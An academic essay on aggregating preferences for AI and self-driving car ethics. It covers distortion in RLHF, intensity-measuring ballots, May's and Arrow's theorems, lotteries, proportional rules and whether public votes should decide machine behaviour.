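Suppose 51 of 100 people value options A and B at 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lean slightly towards A. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins a forced vote by 51 to 49. Yet A's total value is 51 × 0.5 = 25.5, while B's is 25.5 + 49 = 74.5, nearly three times as much.

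The table shows how the same 100 people might answer other ballots if everyone is honest.

| Ballot | The 51 | The 49 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | B | 51 for A, 49 for B |
| Three-way | Either, if they ignore their slight leaning | B | 0 for A, 49 for B |
| Approval | Both | Only B | 51 for A, 100 for B |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 5 for each | 0 for A, 10 for B | 255 for A, 490 + 255 = 745 for B |

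If the intensities were reversed, with 51 people valuing only A and 49 barely preferring B, the forced vote would still be 51 to 49, but A would have about three times the total value of B. No way of counting the forced votes can pick the more valuable option in both cases.

Economists and computer scientists call this loss distortion, a measure Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the largest possible ratio of the best option's total value to the total value of the option a voting rule selects, across all sets of values that fit the votes. The paper uses an example much like the one above, with two camps of equal size and a ratio of 3.

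For two options, the calculation is short if we assume that each person's two values add up to 1, as research on distortion often does. Let p be the winner's share of the vote. In the worst case, the winner's supporters value both options at 0.5 and everybody else values the winner at 0. The winner's average value is then p/2, the loser's is 1 − p/2, and the distortion is

(1 − p/2) / (p/2) = 2/p − 1.

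This is 3 for an even vote, 2.9 at 51:49, 1.9 at 70:30 and 1.2 at 90:10. A large majority therefore limits how bad the mistake can be, but only under the assumption about values. If one person could value B at a million, no majority would rule out a large mistake.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the measure to chatbots trained on people's choices between two responses. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model in which the score gap is k times the difference in value. Values run from 0 to 1, and k sets how reliably people choose what they value more. With k at 5, somebody who values A more than B by 1 chooses A 99% of the time, while somebody who values it more by 0.1 does so only 62% of the time. Wavering therefore gives some information about intensity. But if each user makes one choice, the information is not enough to find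 the response with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k).

The limit is about 1.1 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5, and 5 when k is 10. More reliable answers make the guarantee worse, because a person with a slight preference then votes almost as predictably as one with a strong preference. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative training method, achieves the lowest possible limit. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can do about twice as badly when k is large, and much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original.

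These are worst cases, and real losses may be smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, but gave each training method only one simulated comparison per person and checked the results against held-back ratings. In the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, while a method that also used people's group membership reduced this to 1.08. Using group membership helps most when a group's members share a favourite. These figures could be calculated only from the ratings. A researcher with only the comparisons would not have known whether the loss was about 7% or about 22% of the achievable value.

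### Ballots that ask how much people care

Ratings are the most direct way to measure intensity. A respondent scores each option from 0 to 10, and the difference between the scores shows which option they prefer and by how much. The level of the scores also matters, because two 9s suggest that both options are good, while two 1s suggest that both are bad. But an indifferent respondent and a torn one may both give two 5s, and so could David if the question is about a single crash.

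Ratings also do not always match choices. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people chose one gamble but set a higher price on the other. The paper examines similar reversals in judgements of which treatment is more ethical. Only a survey that collects both ratings and choices can detect these contradictions.

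A simpler ballot asks people to mark which of their preferences are strong. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who slightly prefers pizza to steak or a burger, and Bob, a vegetarian for whom pizza is the only possible choice. They could give identical answers on an ordinary ranked ballot. With one extra mark, Bob can show that everything below pizza is far worse.

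Abbaszadeh and colleagues measure distortion slightly differently. They place people and options in a space, use the distance between a person and an option to measure how bad the option is for that person, and call a preference strong if the distance to the preferred option is less than some fraction α of the distance to the next one. Without marks, no rule that always picks a definite winner can guarantee a distortion below 3. With marks and two options, their bound permits a guarantee as low as about 1.8, at an α of about 0.41. This requires everybody with a strong preference to mark it. If marking is voluntary, the guarantee goes back to 3, because respondents may mark nothing.

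Money gives a finer scale. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with a better one, and collected over 25,000 answers. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer per item than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices, so the amounts were not just noise. The payments were hypothetical, though, and money is a poor measure for moral questions. Many people would refuse to put a price on sparing the 30-year-old, and rich respondents can offer more than poor ones without caring more.

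Quadratic voting replaces money with a budget of credits that the respondent spreads over many questions. Casting v votes on a question costs

v² credits.

The first vote on a question takes 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5, so strong support on any one question quickly uses up credits. Suppose someone has 100 credits for two questions, cares about them in the ratio 3 to 4, and thinks each vote has the same chance of mattering. Their best choice is 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits and matches the ratio of how much they care. If each vote took 1 credit, this person would do best to put all 100 votes on the question they cared about more.

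Quadratic voting measures only how much a person cares about each question relative to the others. A respondent who cared a hundred times as much about both questions would still cast 6 votes on one and 8 on the other. With only one question, a person has no reason not to spend the whole budget on it, so the ballot becomes a forced choice again. People who cast no votes on a question may be indifferent, torn or opposed to using the feature, so the researcher still has to ask why. Respondents also have to see all the questions before they can divide their credits sensibly, which makes this the most demanding of these ballots.

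### Comparing people and trusting their answers

Because one person's 9 may not mean the same as another's, researchers often rescale the answers. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's answers. If one person offers 1 dollar for one improvement and 3 for another, while someone else offers 100 and 300, the rescaled amounts are identical. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much the two people care. Whitfill and Slocum can accept this because they treat all the labels as estimates of one developer's preference. They say explicitly that they are not combining the preferences of different people, which a moral survey usually does.

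A forced vote still implies a comparison between people's preferences, because it counts the 51 people who barely lean towards A as heavily as the 49 for whom A is worthless. Training makes similar trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during an ordinary DPO run and found that 27% ended up worse than they had started, even though the overall loss fell. The choices in the training data could not show whether the gains were worth more than the losses.

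A researcher who rejects all comparisons between people, and so won't add up their ratings, can still use the ratings to see which questions matter most to each person and how many people strongly object to the winning option. For example, it is useful for a designer to know that A won and 49 people rated it 0.

A more practical worry is that voters may exaggerate their ratings. Suppose 60 people rate A at 6 and B at 4, while the other 40 rate A at 4 and B at 6. If everyone rates honestly, A wins by 520 points to 480. If the 40 exaggerate and give A 0 and B 10, B wins by 640 to 360, although the 40 care no more than anyone else. Here the ratings do worse than a forced vote, which A would have won by 60 to 40.

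Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration because extra votes on one question leave fewer credits for the others. The strong marks that Abbaszadeh and colleagues study have no such protection. In their voluntary version, they account for people who leave out a mark but assume every mark is truthful. In an anonymous survey of hypothetical crashes, most people probably have little reason to exaggerate, since one answer among thousands hardly changes the result. The risk grows if an organised group knows that its ratings will determine what a real car does. Storing the plain choice alongside the rating at least lets a researcher check whether the winner depends on a few extreme scores.

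### What to store for each answer

A moral dataset should keep the following for every answer, whatever totals its makers also publish:

- **The question as the respondent saw it**, including the wording (which changed the results of the car surveys considerably), the order of the options, the answers on offer, who makes the decision, and whether the options are single outcomes or policies.
- **A code for the respondent and the time of the answer**, so that researchers can link repeated answers without knowing anyone's name, along with any group information the respondent agrees to share.
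- **Whether A is acceptable and whether B is acceptable**, as two separate answers.
- **The preference**, which can be A, B or neither, with a reason if it is neither.
- **How much the respondent would mind** if the system took the option they did not choose, or took either one if they chose neither.
- **How much they would mind a rule** that always decided such cases by the feature in question.
- **A forced answer**, asked last and labelled as forced, which reveals how people without a preference break ties.

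Applied to the three populations from the car survey, with 100 people in each, the specification gives the following records.

| Record | Split opinion | Indifferent | Want age ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outcomes | Only A for 50, only B for 50 | Both for all 100 | Both for all 100, if age played no part |
| Preference | A for 50, B for 50 | Neither | Neither |
| Reason for "neither" | None needed | Equally good | Age should not count |
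| Would mind the other outcome | Very much | Not at all | Not at all, if age played no part |
| Would mind a rule that always spares the younger person | The 50 who prefer B, very much | Not at all | All 100, very much |
| Forced answer | 50 for A | About 50 for A | About 50 for A |

A survey could ask everyone which option they prefer, ask those who choose neither for their reason, and put the other questions to a random subset of respondents. The preference and the reason are enough to tell these three populations apart.

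## Choosing an action once the distribution of views is known

Even after a survey has recorded how many people prefer each pedestrian, how many don't mind and how many want the car to ignore age, somebody still has to decide what the car does. For each population, the table gives a reasonable response and what the car would do if it followed the majority label from a forced vote.

| Population | A response that fits its views | The forced majority label |
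|---|---|---|
| 50 prefer A, 50 prefer B | Some way of settling a dispute | Tied |
| All 100 indifferent | Whichever is cheaper or simpler | A or B, by chance |
| All 100 want age ignored | Any rule that takes no account of age | A or B, by chance |
| 70 prefer A, 30 prefer B | A, or A most of the time | A |
| 40 prefer A, 60 do not mind | A every time | A |

The label suits the indifferent population but not the one that wants age ignored. With the last two populations, a designer who believes in majority rule doesn't need to know which one voted. A designer who wants to give the losing side something does need to know, because the last population has no losing side.

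### One vote and 99 abstentions

With only two options, majority rule has an unusually strong argument behind it. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides, writes each person's vote as 1 if they prefer A, −1 if they prefer B and 0 if they are indifferent. The rule turns the list of votes into 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

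- **Decisive**: every possible list of votes gives exactly one result.
- **Egalitarian**: if people swap votes with each other, the result stays the same.
- **Neutral**: if everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- **Positively responsive**: if A is winning or tied and one person moves towards A, A wins outright.

The proof starts from the rule being egalitarian, which means that only the numbers of 1s, 0s and −1s matter. If A and B have equally many votes, reversing every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires that reversing every vote also reverses the result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for A then breaks the tie in A's favor, and further votes keep A ahead. By neutrality, the same is true for B.

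Anyone who prefers a rule other than majority rule has to give up at least one of the conditions that together single out majority rule. Requiring twice as many votes for A as for B isn't neutral, counting one person's vote twice isn't egalitarian, and declaring a tie unless everyone agrees isn't positively responsive.

The theorem does not help choose an action for the three fifty-fifty populations. On a ballot that allows abstention, majority rule produces a tie for all of them, but the car must still take some action.

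When only the votes cast are counted, A wins with one vote and 99 abstentions, just as it does by 51 to 49. If the 99 really don't mind, this seems right to me, though many people find it odd. Choosing A pleases one person and goes against nobody's wishes. It's arguably a better result than 51 to 49, which overrules 49 people. Forcing everyone to vote would serve the one person badly. If the other 99 tossed fair coins, A would win about 50% of the time and B about 42%, with a tie in the remaining 8%.

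The result is harder to defend if the 99 abstained for other reasons, though May's conditions treat all of these zeros alike. If they are torn, one confident person settles a case that everyone else finds agonising, and a designer might prefer to seek more information first. If they want the car to ignore age, their zeros are no reason to let one person's view about age decide.

A quorum that counts the vote only if at least 50 of the 100 people express a preference gives up positive responsiveness, and it can let a vote for B make A win. With 49 votes for A and 51 abstentions, there is no decision. If one abstainer then votes for B, the vote reaches the quorum and A wins by 49 to 1. Requiring A to lead by a minimum margin avoids that problem but leaves more ties than a simple majority vote. It seems better to ask abstainers why they abstained.

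In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) included abstention in an experiment on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. For 51,122 users who had answered all 13 questions, they measured how often each user's choices fitted six ethical principles, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who cross legally. They then filled an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates in proportion to the support for each principle. A delegate could give an option 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 used when the principle gave no verdict. For example, the principle about crossing legally gives no verdict if everyone is jaywalking.

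Kuilman and colleagues call this Borda voting. With two options it amounts to May's majority rule with abstentions, as long as a delegate who favours one option gives the other −1. They compared it with a plain majority vote and with letting the largest group of delegates decide everything. Borda voting seemed to respect more principles on average, but the results varied so much between dilemmas that they declined to call it better. They also doubted that the comparison meant much, because it depended on which principles they had managed to formalise. For instance, they left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalise well.

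### What Arrow's framework leaves out

May thought pairwise votes would also be enough to handle longer lists of options. Arrow replied, in a passage Hansen quotes, that this would be true only if the pairwise results were consistent with each other. One majority can prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x, which leaves no obvious choice from all three. Arrow added that with three or more options, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, and adding up rank positions.

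Arrow's framework takes one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and produces a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his requirements. The method must handle any individual preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and not simply follow one person. Society's comparison of two options must depend only on how individuals compare those two. Except in the simplest cases, no method meets all of these requirements.

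Arrow's framework does not take the intensity of preferences into account, so it treats 51 people who barely lean towards A the same as 51 who care deeply. The last requirement rules out inferring intensity from how many other options a person ranks between A and B, as the Borda count in effect does. Arrow imposed this restriction because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

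Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) shows why it is hard to add the intensity of people's preferences back into the decision. (He is not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik.) Many people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution should never be allowed and another thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive, a system that measures intensity might record two opposing preferences, both infinitely strong. Capping them would make a decision possible but would misrepresent both people.

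Arrow's framework represents indifference as a tie. It can't represent conflict, because a ranking must either order or tie each pair of options, and neither describes someone torn between law and music.

David can express his demand that the car ignore age only if the options are rules for the car, because he can then rank an age-blind rule first.

### Equal treatment as a third candidate

A vote for "either" is an abstention, whereas "treat both equally" is an option that can win. If one of 100 voters chooses "spare the younger" and the other 99 abstain, a self-driving car that follows the vote spares the younger. If the 99 vote for equal treatment instead, it doesn't. Counting the two answers as one can therefore change the decision.

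An option that more than half of voters rank first beats every other option head to head, because those voters alone are a majority in each contest. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment of men and women, 97.9% chose it, so it would have beaten both "save women" and "save men". Majority rule also worked as it should in their forced-choice condition, but that condition didn't offer equal treatment, the most popular policy.

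Some voting rules don't guarantee that a majority's first choice wins. Under the Borda count with three options, an option is certain to win only if more than two thirds of voters rank it first. Suppose a share s of voters rank equal treatment first and everybody else ranks it last. With two points for first place and one for second, it averages 2s points. A rival that comes second for the first group and first for everybody else averages s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s, so equal treatment beats it only when s is above 2/3. Equal treatment of men and women has easily enough support to meet that requirement. In Bigman and Gray's second study, only 61.1% chose equal treatment of young and old, but it would probably still win because few people who want to save the young would rank saving the old above equal treatment.

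Adding a candidate doesn't always change the winner. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to choose between a child, an elderly person and a specific impartial rule, most answers favoured the child.

The voting method matters more when the ballot lists several impartial policies. Suppose 40 people want to spare the younger, and 60 want the car to ignore age but disagree about how, with 20 each for inaction, a lottery and alternation. If people vote only for their first choice, "spare the younger" wins with 40 votes. If the 60 all prefer any impartial policy to one based on age, "spare the younger" loses every head-to-head contest by 60 to 40. A method that elects only an option that beats every other head-to-head would never choose it, even if each impartial policy loses to one of the other two.

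Independence of clones requires that adding near-copies of an option not change which kind of option wins. Baum and Slavkovik describe this requirement as relatively uncontroversial, but plurality voting fails it here. A designer could also hold two votes, one on whether age may count and another on which age-blind rule to use.

People's lower-ranked choices still matter when their favourite is unavailable. According to lecture slides from ICMS, a mathematical research centre in Edinburgh, Arrow didn't believe that society really has preferences, and saw the social ranking as a contingency plan. If the law ruled out a lottery, for example, the car's designer would need to know which rule came next.

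### A real split

Better options can't remove a disagreement between people who want opposite things. Suppose 60 people want the car to spare the younger pedestrian, 40 want it to spare the older one, and the car faces 100 such crashes.

| Response | Younger spared | Older spared | People who get their way in an average crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Fair coin in each crash | About 50 | About 50 | 50% |
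| Random dictatorship | About 60 | About 40 | 52% |
| Proportional influence | 60 | 40 | 52% |

Random dictatorship means drawing one person at random for each crash and doing what they want. Proportional influence fixes each camp's share of the decisions in advance instead of leaving it to chance. Both give each camp a share that matches its size, but they satisfy fewer people on average than majority rule does, so majority rule is better if the only aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible. The other two make sense if it's unfair for the same 40 people to lose every time.

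A lottery can suit both a split population and one that wants age ignored, but for different reasons. In a split population, a coin toss is fair to the people who voted, because neither camp imposes its view on the other. If everyone wants age ignored, the coin toss is fair to the pedestrians, because each has the same chance of survival regardless of age.

A weighted lottery that gives the younger pedestrian a 60% chance of survival might be a sensible compromise between camps of 60 and 40, but David would reject it because the car would still be using age. The timing of the draw also matters. If a designer tossed a coin once and then always spared whichever age group won, both camps would have had an equal chance of getting their rule, but David would end up with a car that discriminates by age in every crash.

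Lotteries also have drawbacks that don't depend on how people are divided. A coin toss can lead a car to kill three people when swerving would kill only one. Two families may find it hard to accept that the same car handled identical crashes differently. And if the public is split between using a lottery and sparing the younger, the lottery isn't neutral, because one side wants it.

### Averaging and the minority

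Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that the averaging system Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine data does not give a minority its fair share, even though it counts every person's weights equally.

Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups, with the minority making up a share α < 1/2 of the population. Everyone in a group has the same vector of weights, and all vectors have length 1, so they differ only in direction. The groups disagree about some pairs of outcomes, and the researchers ask how often the minority gets its way in those cases.

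If the outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction, the two groups disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. The averaged vector lies between the two. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. The following figures are for a minority of 30%.

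| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

A proportional share would be 30% in every row, but the minority always gets less, and it gets least when the groups disagree most. If the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, the average points in the majority's direction and the minority gets nothing.

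This assumes honest answers. If the groups report their vectors strategically, the majority can always choose a report that makes the average equal to what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed reports that neither group could improve on given the other's. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every disputed case. One exists only if the angle between the groups' true preferences is less than

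180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

For a 30% minority, the limit is about 155 degrees. Above that angle, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups wouldn't need to coordinate if individuals knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

The honest-answer result is more worrying for existing systems, because people who clicked on dilemmas in an online game didn't know how their answers would be combined and couldn't submit weights directly. Members of real groups also differ from one another, although Feffer and colleagues say the problem would remain. The model can't represent people without a preference, because a vector whose weights are all zero has no direction. It therefore describes a split between two camps, and we can learn little from it about a population that is mostly indifferent.

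In the setting they consider, taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to exaggerate. But with two uniform groups, the median person always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every disputed case even when everyone is honest.

Random dictatorship does better on both counts. Nobody gains by lying, because an answer matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. The minority also gets its proportional share on average. But Feffer and colleagues report that economists have found the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions. People may also trust a colleague's judgement more than a stranger's. Feffer and colleagues suggest that discussion alongside voting might produce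 better results than any formula.

Another problem is that the person drawn may have no preference. If 40 people prefer A and 60 don't mind, a draw from forced answers can still choose B. Drawing again whenever the person doesn't mind would always give A, but this works only if the survey let people say they didn't mind.

### Sharing decisions over many cases

Proportional rules avoid most of the randomness in random dictatorship by keeping track of who has already got their way. Chandak and colleagues start from the case where 51% of voters always vote together and so control every decision under majority rule. They look for rules under which any group that always agrees approves of a share of decisions at least as large as its share of voters.

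In this version of the Method of Equal Shares, each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of decisions. The supporters of an option split its cost equally, and the option with the lowest cost per supporter wins. With 100 voters and 10 crashes, each decision costs 10. The 60 voters who want to spare the younger each pay a sixth per crash, so they win the first six crashes and run out of money. The other 40 each pay a quarter per crash and win the last four.

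That order would be strange for a car, since a pedestrian's chances would depend on whether the crash came early or late. Another rule they study, Sequential Phragmén, can decide each case as it arrives, even when the total number of cases is unknown. Voters in effect earn money at the same steady rate, and a side wins when its supporters can pay. The two camps would then win three and two of the first five crashes, with their wins mixed together.

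In a test on the Moral Machine data, Chandak and colleagues had their models of 197 countries each vote for a favourite among 100 outcomes in each of 100 rounds. They chose outcomes on which the countries disagreed, because random ones produced very similar preferences. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country.

The combined model made the same decision as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84% of rounds. Equal representation in the training data therefore did not produce equal influence on the decisions. The five tested rules that aim at proportional influence all spread satisfaction more evenly and did more for the worst-off quarter of countries. In a separate test on American election ballots, one of these rules made outcomes more equal with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

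These results are promising for a designer worried about permanent minorities, but the voters were models of countries, so the test provides no evidence about minorities within a country. Chandak and colleagues warn against using the models in real applications. Also, no proportional rule in their setting can guarantee that voters never gain by misreporting their views.

Proportional rules require information about who is indifferent, even when majority rule doesn't. In the population where 40 prefer A and 60 don't mind, all 100 would approve A, and the Method of Equal Shares would choose A every time. If the ballot forced a choice and 30 of the 60 always clicked "B" out of habit, the rule would treat them as a minority that prefers B and choose B in 30 of every 100 crashes. The 40 people who care would get their less preferred action in those crashes, with no benefit to anyone else.

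A proportional rule cannot partly satisfy a demand for equal treatment. Suppose 60 people want the car to spare the younger person and 40 want it to toss a coin. A proportional rule would spare the younger person in 60 of every 100 crashes and toss a coin in the other 40, so the younger person would survive about 80 times. The 40 wanted a car that never uses age, but this one uses it in 60 of the 100 crashes. Dividing decisions proportionally works when people care about how many cases go their way, but not when they object to the other side's rule being used at all.

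Some systems can refer a case to a person. Baum and Slavkovik include this among the things a machine might do when no option is permissible, and suggest that a doctor's role can be a good reason to let their judgement shape a decision. Referral could suit a hospital choosing between two kidney patients whom most people find hard to rank. It would waste the doctor's time if nobody minded which option was chosen, and a car about to crash can't wait for an answer. Referral also doesn't end a split, because the doctor will side with somebody, but it adds a person who knows the details of the case and has to answer for the decision.

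### Should machine ethics come from votes at all?

All of these methods assume that the public's views should decide what the machine does. Seth Baum thinks the case for that assumption is weak, because society has no single view for a machine to adopt. Designers must decide who has a say (standing), how to find out their views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), and different choices can lead to very different machines.

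In one of his examples, a car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, which gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust. Measurement is also a problem if a passenger cares about the environment but drives fast, because the car would learn one thing by watching her and another by asking her. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Designers can't leave these questions to the machine, because it would need a method for answering them and somebody has to choose that method, much as women in many countries first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

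Baum considers three reasons for using public views anyway. The first is that a crowd is wiser than an individual, but "wiser" needs a standard, and if the standard is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular. The second is that designers can avoid making ethical decisions themselves, which he thinks is false. The third is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. He finds this admirable but of limited help, because it doesn't settle whose views to count or how to count them.

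Forced choice illustrates Seth Baum's point about measurement. A researcher who leaves out the option "treat both equally" has made an ethical decision, probably without noticing, and the published majority label doesn't show it. Baum and Slavkovik, who share Seth Baum's worry about hidden moral choices, also argue that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, other people's views about nudity are irrelevant. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that individuals should have the final say over some matters, and proved that this can't always be combined with other reasonable conditions on a voting method.

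These objections have good replies. A designer who ignores the public still has to decide whose interests count and how to weigh them, as Seth Baum accepts. He also grants that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, which seems worthwhile when the alternative is a few engineers deciding alone. Baum and Slavkovik want to keep social aggregation but state its assumptions openly, so that people can challenge and revise them.

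Conitzer and colleagues' 2024 criticism of chatbot training supports the same conclusion. If companies are already combining people's preferences, it's better for them to choose the method deliberately.

I think the objections count most against the idea that a vote makes an action permissible. If a majority preferred cars that favoured one race, few people would think that settled the matter, and a more detailed ballot wouldn't change their minds. A designer can instead decide beforehand which grounds for a decision are unacceptable and let the public choose among the remaining rules. The German commission took something like the first step when it recommended that cars make no distinction by personal features. Its members imposed a view, but they did so publicly, so anyone who thinks cars should favour children can argue with them.
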